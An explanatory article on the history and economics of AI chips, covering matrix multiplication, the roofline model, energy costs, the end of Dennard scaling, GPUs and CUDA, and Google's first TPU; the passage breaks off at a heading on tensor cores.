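# AI chips from CPUs to GPUs to Transformer hardware, and the forecast of full specialisation by 2030

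## What a chip does when it runs a neural network

AI chips are processors that carry out the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Researchers first ran these networks on general-purpose processors (CPUs). From about 2009 they moved to graphics processors (GPUs), and later to chips that Google, Nvidia and others designed around a single operation, matrix multiplication. The newest designs are tailored to the Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models. Each move made the arithmetic faster and cheaper but left the chips less able to run other programs. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that "totally-specialized AI-specific chips" would likely exist by the end of the decade, and that hardware would then have little room left to improve faster than Moore's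 law. How plausible this is depends on how much a chip can gain from a closer fit to its task.

### The workload is matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the simplest kind of layer, every neuron reads the same inputs. The weights then form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and the chip computes the neurons' sums by multiplying the inputs by this table. When the chip processes a batch of several input lists together, the inputs also form a table, and one matrix multiplication computes all the layer's sums for the batch.

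Real networks contain steps other than matrix multiplication, but these account for almost none of the arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) counted the operations in one layer of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of them. The rest went to rescaling numbers and to steps that treat each number separately, such as adding a constant.

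A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, which take up 2 million bytes if every number is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. For one list of inputs, each neuron needs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, so the layer needs about 2 million operations. The chip has to fetch all the weights and move another 4,000 bytes of inputs and outputs, so it does about one operation for each byte it moves.

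When 1,000 lists go through the same layer, the operations grow a thousandfold, to 2 billion, but the chip still needs to fetch the million weights only once. The weights, inputs and outputs now take up 2 million bytes each, so the chip moves 6 million bytes in total and performs 333 operations per byte. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity. For a batch of B lists, D inputs and F neurons in 16-bit numbers, it equals BDF / (BD + DF + BF). *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is close to B, the number of lists that share one reading of the weights, when B is small compared with D and F.

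### Arithmetic speed and memory speed

Two ratings of a chip matter here. Its peak FLOP/s is the number of operations on numbers with a fractional part that it can perform per second. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can read from or write to its memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, combined the two in a formula that chip designers still use:

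attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the line slopes upward and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner is where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. A computation with lower intensity is memory-bound, so the chip's arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. A computation with higher intensity is compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up.

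Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its corner therefore lies at about 295 operations per byte. The example layer falls on either side of it, depending on the batch:

| | One input list | 1,000 input lists |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 million | 2 billion |
| Bytes moved | 2.004 million | 6 million |
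| Arithmetic intensity | 1 | 333 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.002 microseconds | 2.0 microseconds |
| Time for the memory traffic | 0.6 microseconds | 1.8 microseconds |
| Highest possible share of peak FLOP/s | 0.3% | 100% |

A thousand times the work takes a little over three times as long. These figures are best cases, and real runs are slower. Austin and colleagues put the achievable speed of an H100 at 80 to 85% of its rated peak. A matrix this small could also stay in on-chip memory after the first read, but the weights of a large language model take up many gigabytes and do not fit.

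The corner used to lie much further to the left, and it has moved because designers have found arithmetic much easier to add than bandwidth. The AMD Opteron X2, the first example Williams and colleagues used, could do 17.6 billion FLOP/s and read 15 billion bytes per second, which puts its corner near 1. Its successor had slightly more than four times the arithmetic capacity and the same bandwidth, which moved the corner to 4.4. A computation with an intensity of 2 could keep the Opteron X2 fully busy but would use less than 1% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. The comparison is loose because the Opteron figures are for 64-bit numbers, but the direction is clear.

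This affects training and inference differently. In training, the developer's program runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights. Each layer needs one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, one to work out how the error depends on the layer's inputs and one to do the same for its weights. In inference, the finished network answers queries with its weights fixed. Training text exists in advance, so thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) can go through a layer at once. A model that writes text has to finish each token before it can start the next, so the matrices shrink to a few rows or a single one, as in the left-hand column above. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes the matrix products as mostly limited by arithmetic in training and mostly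 limited by memory in token-by-token generation. Reading the user's prompt, called "prefill", behaves more like training, while producing the answer is called "decode". An operator can raise the intensity by batching many users' requests together, though this makes users wait somewhat longer.

Ivanov and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that training is memory-bound. On Nvidia's V100 GPUs, matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations in a BERT layer but took only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations took 39%, because each of those steps reads a large array, does very little to it and writes it back. Both conclusions hold, because arithmetic limits the speed of the matrix products and memory limits the speed of the steps between them. Merging neighbouring steps in software kept intermediate results on the chip and made the layer 1.3 times faster on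 the same hardware. The measurements also show the limit of a chip that is good at only one thing. If the V100's matrix multiplication were infinitely fast and nothing else changed, the unmerged layer would run only about 2.6 times faster.

### Where the energy goes

Energy explains more of the history of AI chips than speed does, because the heat a chip gives off limits how fast it can run. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) lists the energy used by the basic steps of a computation in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. John Hennessy is a computer architect and former president of Stanford, and his figures go back to measurements by a Stanford colleague, Mark Horowitz.

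| Step | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Accessing a register (the storage next to the arithmetic) | 6 |
| Controlling one instruction in a modern CPU | 20–40 |
| Accessing the nearest cache | 10 |
| Accessing the third-level cache | 100 |
| Accessing memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

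The numbers describe a 45-nanometre manufacturing process from the late 2000s. Every entry has fallen since, but the argument depends on their proportions. When one instruction triggers one 16-bit multiplication, the processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules to fetch, decode and schedule the instruction, and at least 6 for registers. The multiplication itself uses 1.1 picojoules, between 2 and 4% of the total.

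If one instruction instead multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices, it performs 4,096 multiplications, which use about 4,500 picojoules. The 20 to 40 picojoules used for control are then less than 1% of the total. Registers also use less energy per operation, because each number is fetched once and used in 16 multiplications.

Commercial chips follow this pattern. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 picojoules. A plain instruction that multiplies and adds 16-bit numbers does 1.5 picojoules of arithmetic, so the overhead is twenty times as large. An instruction for Nvidia's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one operation, does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the total. Google went further with its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator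 it installed in its data centres in 2015. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), one 12-byte instruction runs a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for one clock cycle per input in the batch. With a batch of 200, that is 13 million multiplications and as many additions. The grid is a systolic array, meaning that its cells pass numbers to one another, which avoids most memory accesses.

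By Dally's figures, removing all the instruction overhead from a GPU that already has tensor cores would cut the energy used by its matrix instructions by about a fifth, which is the most that can still be saved in this way. The earlier move from single multiplications to matrix instructions cut the energy per operation by more than a factor of ten.

Matrix instructions do little to reduce the energy used to read memory outside the chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives newer figures of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 for each bit read from memory, or 80 for a 16-bit number. Reading one number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. The same ratio is about 290 in the 45-nanometre figures that Dally uses. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the energy needed for arithmetic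 has fallen faster than the energy needed for memory access. In the one-input example above, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition, so nearly all the energy goes into fetching. Better multipliers cannot reduce the fetching energy per operation, but using each weight more often per fetch, storing it in fewer bits or keeping it on the chip can.

The same priorities appear in the way designers divide up the silicon. Hennessy compares a core of Intel's Skylake CPU with Google's second TPU, from 2017:

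| Share of the area | Skylake CPU core | TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (in the CPU, cache) | 33% | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 21% | 39% |
| Control | 30% | 2% |
| Memory management | 12% | – |
| Interfaces to other chips | – | 15% |
| Other | 4% | – |

One column covers a core and the other a whole chip, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the control row still stands out. A CPU has to run programs whose next step depends on results it does not yet have, so much of its circuitry predicts which way a program will branch and reorders instructions to avoid idle time. The steps of a neural network are known before it starts, so Google's engineers could leave that circuitry out. Control also took up 2% of the area in the first TPU.

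Yet the share for arithmetic only doubles, from 21% to 39%, far too little to explain the difference in speed. The first TPU peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Intel Haswell CPU that Jouppi and colleagues compared it with reached 2.6 trillion on a chip at least twice the size. Most of the gap comes from the kind of arithmetic unit. A circuit that can only multiply and add 8-bit integers is tiny, so tens of thousands fit where a CPU has a few hundred units that are more versatile.

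### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

For decades hardly anyone needed such chips, because CPUs improved so quickly. Moore's law, which Gordon Moore first put forward in 1965, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't cover power use, but Robert Dennard showed in 1974 that smaller transistors could also run on a lower voltage.

Hennessy (2020) gives the power a switching transistor draws as its frequency times its capacitance times the square of its voltage. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, voltage can fall by the same factor, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then draws about half as much power (1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7²), so twice as many transistors produce the same heat per square millimetre.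 Manufacturers could therefore sell chips with more transistors and higher clock speeds that ran no hotter.

The scheme broke down when voltage stopped falling. Below a certain voltage, transistors no longer switch off properly and leak current all the time. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, and in 2011 the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* said the power problem was getting worse for this reason. With voltage fixed, a transistor that shrinks by the same amount and speeds up draws as much power as before, so the heat per area doubles with every generation. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds roughly level and putting several cores on a chip. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, CPU performance growth slowed as a result, from about 52% a year until 2003 to 23%, then to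 12% from 2011, and more recently to 3 to 4%.

Moore's law has slowed but not stopped, so designers still get more transistors, but a chip's power limit prevents it from running them all at full speed. Under a fixed power limit, a chip's speed is its power divided by the energy per operation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so to reach its 989 trillion FLOP/s it can use only about 0.7 picojoules per operation, including control, data movement and leakage. If control alone took 20 picojoules per operation, the same 700 watts would allow only 35 trillion FLOP/s. Specialisation reduces the energy per operation, which makes it a way round the end of Dennard scaling. In the research group Epoch AI's database of more than 100 AI accelerators, the raw operations per second of GPUs rose by about 20% a year, and specialisation added further gains through matrix units and shorter number formats.

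### Five degrees of specialisation

How specialised a chip is can be put on a scale of five steps. The examples for the last two come from start-ups.

| Degree | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| General processor | Intel Skylake | Nothing; it runs any program |
| GPU | Nvidia GTX 580 | Speed on programs that do not split into many identical strands |
| Programmable AI accelerator | Google TPU | Graphics and most other parallel programs |
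| Chip for one architecture | Etched Sohu | Networks other than Transformers |
| Chip for one model | Taalas HC1 | Every model except the one in its circuits |

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was trained on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost $499 each. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) lists each card at 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. The GTX 580 could run any program that applied the same instructions to many numbers at once. A TPU also accepts new programs, but its compiler has to lay out the work in advance for a grid that does little except multiply matrices. Sohu, which Etched announced in 2024, fixes the structure of the Transformer in hardware, but not the weights. Taalas's chip has the weights of one language model built into its circuit.

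*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, grades chip designs similarly. It rates operations per watt as low for CPUs, medium for GPUs, high for TPUs and similar chips, and very high for fixed-function chips. Its ranking for flexibility is nearly the reverse. Changing the code takes seconds on a CPU, minutes on a TPU and months on a fixed-function chip, because it requires making a new chip. These are the surveyors' judgements, not measurements. The course Stanford CS149 (2025) cites measurements for one task from a 2010 paper on the Fourier transform, a standard step in signal processing. GPU cores needed a fifth to a seventh of the chip area that CPU cores needed for the same speed. A circuit built only for the transform matched one CPU core with about a thousandth of the area and a hundredth of the power.

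Chips do not always fit on one step. An H100 is a GPU with matrix units inside it, and Reuther and colleagues put those units in the same class as the TPU. The term ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is also used inconsistently. Google's engineers use it for the TPU, which is programmable, while Reuther and colleagues reserve it for chips with a fixed function. ASICs in that narrower sense are rare in AI, which they attribute to most customers needing the same hardware to run several different models.

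TPUs and GPUs with tensor cores have already cut most of the energy used for control, and most of what remains goes to moving data. The last step in specialisation reduces this data movement by building one model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them from outside memory. Those fetches use most of the energy when a model generates one token at a time for one user. In exchange, the owner needs a new chip for every new model.

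## From CPUs to GPUs, up to 2012

Engineers were building chips for neural networks two decades before GPUs became the main hardware for them. Mackie, Graf and colleagues (1987) argued in *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* that useful networks would need special-purpose chips. Their three Bell Labs designs all placed the arithmetic next to the stored weights to reduce data movement, and designers of AI chips still follow the same reasoning. Companies soon began selling neural chips, but no lasting market developed.

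### The neural chips of the 1990s

Intel introduced one of the first neural network chips in 1989, the 80170 or ETANN (Electronically Trainable Analog Neural Network). According to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, it contained 64 analogue neurons. An analogue circuit represents numbers as voltages or currents, so it can multiply with far fewer transistors than a digital circuit, but with less precision.

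Bell Labs combined analogue and digital circuits in a chip called ANNA, which read handwritten characters. *An analog neural network processor and its application to high-speed character recognition* (Boser, Säckinger and colleagues, 1991) reported that the chip did up to 2,000 multiplications and additions at once. The chip ran a network with more than 130,000 connections and classified over 1,000 characters per second. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) reported that, despite the chip's lower precision, its error rate of 5% was about the same as in a simulation with 32-bit numbers. On a circuit board that paired ANNA with a digital signal processor, networks ran 10 to 100 times faster than on the signal processor alone.

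Adaptive Solutions, a start-up in Oregon, chose a digital and more flexible design for its CNAPS system. Its goals included running every neural-network algorithm and training networks on the chip itself (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991, *CNAPS*). That makes CNAPS a programmable AI accelerator, on the same step of the specialisation scale as Google's TPU of 2015. The complete system cost $55,000.

These chips were faster than the ordinary processors of their day, but each design stayed the same while CPUs improved. If a special chip starts out A times as fast as a CPU, and CPU speed grows by a fraction g each year, the lead lasts

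ln A / ln(1 + g) years.

CPUs became 52% faster each year until 2003, which was enough to erase a tenfold lead in five and a half years. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. In three years CPUs became 3.5 times as fast, so a chip designed to be ten times faster than the CPUs on sale when work began was less than three times faster at launch, and it lost that lead over the next two and a half years.

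Specialised hardware is worth building only if general-purpose chips take long enough to catch up with it. CPUs improved by 12% a year after 2011, and at that rate a tenfold lead would last 20 years. The end of Dennard scaling therefore made specialised chips a much better investment than they had been in 1990.

Dedicated machine-learning hardware had other problems besides speed. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) wrote that it "typically ends up in disaster", and one of them had seen several such projects at first hand. The machines were expensive and unreliable, and they became obsolete within a few years. Their software was poor, and researchers could not share their results with anyone who lacked the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that the company making the CNAPS chip went out of business before CNAPS went on sale. Hooker adds that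 there was no consumer market to pay for successive versions.

### How a GPU works

GPUs had such a market. Steinkraus and colleagues noted that high-end graphics cards cost only $200 to $500 because manufacturers made them in huge numbers for ordinary PCs. New, faster models came out often and could still run the old programs. GPUs were also improving faster than CPUs, so their lead over CPUs grew with each generation, whereas the neural chips' lead had shrunk. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) also attributes the fall in GPU prices to competition in the video-game market.

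GPUs were originally designed to calculate the colour of every pixel in an image. The same short program runs for each pixel, and no pixel depends on the result of another, so the chip can process as many at once as it has circuits for. Matrix multiplication has a similar structure, because each entry in the result is a separate sum.

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes how this works on Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores in 30 groups of eight. A program divides its work into thousands of threads, each of which may compute a single number. The card issues each instruction once for a bundle of 32 threads, and each thread applies it to its own data. A CPU of the time could apply one instruction to at most four 32-bit numbers. Bundling reduces the control work per operation, but if threads in a bundle need to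 take different branches of the program, the card has to run the branches one after another.

The card's main memory delivers about 100 billion bytes per second, several times as much as a CPU's. It reaches this rate only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so that the hardware can merge their requests. Each group of cores also has 16 kilobytes of much faster memory that its threads share. While a thread waits for data from main memory, the card runs other threads whose data has already arrived. This let the GPU's designers keep caches and control circuits small and use the space for arithmetic, whereas a CPU uses large caches to shorten the wait.

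### Programming before and after CUDA

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for non-graphics work had to express the calculation as graphics. Steinkraus and colleagues stored each matrix as an image and had the card draw a shape over it, so that the program for colouring pixels did the arithmetic. Pixels could not exchange data, so adding up the products for one neuron took several passes. Training a two-layer network required about twenty of these pixel programs.

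The gains were modest on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. With 1,000 neurons in the hidden layer, an Nvidia card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the team's own program on a Pentium 4. But Intel's optimised mathematics library made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the GPU's lead to 1.5 times. With 200 neurons, the CPU was faster. An ATI card was faster than the Nvidia card, but it used 24-bit numbers and its error rate was about twice as high.

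*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) found much the same with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They copied each patch of the image into a row of a table, so that one matrix multiplication applied all the filters to all the patches. With a good matrix library, this ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original CPU code, while the GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. The GPU was therefore only about a third faster than well-written CPU code. The copying method mattered more in the long run, because it let any chip good at matrix multiplication run convolutional networks well.

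In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C. Threads could now share intermediate results and wait for one another, so programmers could write a sum as an ordinary loop. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, 2008) explained that GPUs of the time had from 32 to 240 cores, and software had to scale with them. CUDA programs therefore divide their work into independent blocks, which the card assigns to whatever cores it has. A researcher could write a program once and expect it to run faster on the next card, which had never been true of the neural chips.

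### The experiments of 2009 to 2013

Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer was slow. When they multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the calculation took only 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds, and copying the data took the rest. So they kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. For comparison, they ran the best CPU library they could find on the same machine. The table gives the time each processor needed for a million training examples.

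| Inputs × neurons | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The speed-up rose from 16 to 68 mainly because the CPU slowed down. Between those two rows, the number of weights grew 8.8-fold and the GPU's time grew 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time grew 31-fold. If the CPU had slowed only in proportion to the weights, the speed-up would have been about 19. On networks of many small matrices, the GPU was about ten times faster. Even so, the GPU cut training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. Earlier deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

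*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used the same model of card to test whether plain networks needed cleverer methods or only more computing. The researchers trained the networks with ordinary backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to adjust the weights. Their program kept distorting the training images, so a network rarely trained on the same one twice. The best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method. The difference was only four digits in 10,000, so it is safer to say that the plain network matched the elaborate ones than that it beat them.

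Training took 114.5 hours on the GPU. The CPU was about 40 times slower and would have needed around six months. The program processed one image at a time and used each 4-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, an arithmetic intensity of only 0.5 operations per byte. The GPU's advantage therefore depended more on its memory bandwidth than on its arithmetic speed.

A team at Google reached a much larger scale with CPUs alone. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion weights, trained on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores, and each copy of the network occupied 169 machines. One neuron learned to distinguish faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no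 face".

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with three servers, each containing four GTX 680 gaming cards. In a couple of days they trained a network with 1.8 billion weights, whose best neuron recognised faces with 88% accuracy on a similar test. (Hooker gives their hardware as two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the three servers had 24 cores and 12 GPUs.) The servers needed a fast network because a GPU could work out the weight adjustments for one image in milliseconds, while sending 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. With 16 servers the team trained a network of 11 billion weights, but its best neuron did slightly worse on faces, at 86.5%.

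AlexNet appeared between those two experiments, in 2012, and did more than either to convince other researchers. It won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. Its designers split the network across both cards because it did not fit into one card's 3 gigabytes of memory.

### The hardware lottery

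Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out backpropagation by the 1980s and applied it to convolutional networks in 1989, but by her account deep networks took about three decades to become widely accepted. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which had to fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel. Software also contributed, because AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which were better suited to programs based on logical rules. GPUs, which were developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks.

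The GPU experiments give this some support. Cireşan and colleagues got their result by running an old algorithm on a new chip. When Steinkraus and colleagues looked for methods to run on a GPU, they rejected decision trees, support vector machines and several other popular alternatives to neural networks because these needed too much memory access. Coates and colleagues changed their network to suit the chip. Their first program ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of over a trillion. They then made groups of neurons take input from the same patch of the image, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main operations reached 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s.

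Other evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. Hooker writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on CPUs, but Google did it, at a cost few others could afford. Support vector machines could also run on GPUs, since Raina and colleagues cite a version from 2008. And chips built for neural networks existed around 1990 but led to no breakthrough. Hooker attributes this to scattered efforts and a lack of shared software, and the chips were certainly small.

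The most serious objection is that early chips would have been too slow for neural networks even if they had been designed to suit them. At 52% a year, the 40-fold gain that Cireşan and colleagues measured equals about nine years of CPU progress. A chip with the same advantage in 1989 would have been about as fast as a CPU from 1998. By the growth rates given earlier, the team's best network would have taken more than ten years to train on that CPU. The data was also missing, since ImageNet's labelled photographs did not exist before 2009. On this view, neural networks won because they improve as computing gets cheaper, which is a real merit of the idea.

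The calculation is rough, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on different hardware. But it suggests that poor hardware fit explains only the last part of the delay. That part still matters because CPU progress slowed to 23% a year after 2003, and at that rate CPUs would have needed about 18 years to match a 40-fold gain. GPUs probably brought deep learning forward by a decade or more for everyone without Google's budget.

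*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can in turn direct the design of hardware. They had little influence on the graphics cards used up to 2012, which Nvidia sold mainly to gamers. AlexNet's success gave chip designers a reason to build for neural networks again, and this time CPUs were improving too slowly to catch up.

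## Chips built for matrix multiplication, 2013 to 2020

Google's engineers had discussed special chips for their data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have used them could run on spare computers for almost nothing. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognise speech, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the company therefore started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training.

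Google designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. To save time, the engineers made it an add-on card that receives its instructions from the server's CPU, and left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero. Google built the chip for its own use, so it did not need to find a market, which the makers of neural chips in the 1990s had failed to do.

### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

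The TPU's grid of multipliers is a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described in the late 1970s. The name refers to the heartbeat, because data moves through the grid in regular pulses. A grid of three by three cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three neurons, with these weights:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
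| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The chip first loads one weight into each cell, arranged as in the table. Three input lists then go through the layer: A = (1, 2, 3), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (7, 8, 9). The first number of each list enters the top row from the left. The second enters the middle row one cycle later, and the third enters the bottom row one cycle after that. In every cycle, each cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input on to the right.

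| Cycle | Enters top row | Enters middle row | Enters bottom row | Busy cells | Finished sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | – |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | A1 = 13 |
| 4 | – | 8 | 6 | 7 | A2 = 8, B1 = 31 |
| 5 | – | – | 9 | 6 | A3 = 11, B2 = 20, C1 = 49 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 3 | B3 = 29, C2 = 32 |
| 7 | – | – | – | 1 | C3 = 47 |

The left-hand column computes A1, the sum for list A and neuron 1. In cycle 1 the top cell computes 1 × 2 = 2 and passes the 2 down. In cycle 2 the middle cell computes 2 × 1 and adds the 2 to get 4. In cycle 3 the bottom cell computes 3 × 3, adds the 4 and sends out 13. The delays between the rows ensure that each input arrives at the same time as the right partial sum.

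The whole job takes 27 multiplications. A processor that kept nothing between steps would need 27 instructions and 54 reads from memory, one input and one weight for each multiplication. It would also store and reload the partial sums. The grid needs one instruction and reads each of the nine weights and nine inputs only once. Partial sums stay in the grid until they are complete.

The saving grows with the size of the grid. For a batch of 200 lists on the TPU's 256 by 256 grid, the simple method needs 26 million reads, while the systolic array needs about 117,000, roughly 225 times fewer. CPUs and GPUs read memory less often than the simple method does because they keep numbers in registers, though reading registers also uses energy.

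Filling and emptying the grid wastes some capacity. In the example, the nine cells are busy for 27 of their 63 cell-cycles. The TPU avoids most of this waste by sending the next set of inputs in directly behind the last. It also holds a second set of weights in the grid to use next.

### What Google measured

The first TPU had 28 megabytes of on-chip memory for intermediate results and sums, but it read its weights from external memory at only 34 billion bytes per second. Loading the 65,536 weights needed to fill the grid took about 1,350 clock cycles. A batch of 200 lists kept the grid busy for only 200 of those cycles, or 15% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues measured 13% for the network with that batch size.

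The six networks tested represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. Two were plain networks of the kind described earlier (MLPs), two were LSTMs, which process sequences one step at a time, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs). The MLPs accounted for 61% of TPU use, the LSTMs for 29% and the CNNs for 5%. The baselines were an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both in use at Google in 2015. Speeds in the table are per chip, relative to the CPU.

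| Network | K80 GPU | TPU | Share of the TPU's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 13% |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 11% |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4% |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3% |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 93% |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 15% |

On average the TPU was 14.5 times as fast as the CPU, or 29 times when the average is weighted by how much Google used each network. It was 13 to 15 times as fast as the GPU. But LSTM1 ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU, because memory limited its speed. The TPU was much faster in most of the other comparisons, even though most of its multipliers were idle. This was acceptable because 8-bit multipliers take up little chip area and use little energy.

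The TPU also performed better under limits on response time. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. The CPU and GPU could meet that limit only with batches of about 16, which held the GPU to 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU could meet it with batches of 200, running at 80% of its maximum throughput.

The best-known result, that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, excludes the power used by the accelerators' host servers. With that power included, the advantage was 17 to 34 times over the CPU and 14 to 16 times over the GPU.

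The CPU and GPU baselines left out some optimisations that could have narrowed the TPU's lead. Google's CPU programs used floating-point numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. An 8-bit CPU version of one network ran about 3.5 times as fast as the original. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt of added power would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Google also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which in one test made it 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power. Google published no prices, so outsiders cannot check whether the TPU met its cost target.

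Nvidia objected to the choice of GPU. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that the K80's design dated from 2009 and that Nvidia had never optimised it for deep learning, according to *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* (Tyson, 2017). Huang said the newer P40 ran inference 26 times as fast as the K80, which would make it twice as fast as the TPU. Nvidia rated the P40 at 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

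But the P40 did not exist when Google installed the TPU, and it was made with a newer manufacturing process. Even so, its peak speed per rated watt was only about a sixth of the TPU's. Jouppi and colleagues had already noted that nobody knew how much of the P40's peak speed could be used within a 7-millisecond response limit. They also estimated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. The TPU did outperform the hardware of 2015, but part of its lead came from using lower-precision numbers and from being compared with an old GPU.

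### Tensor cores

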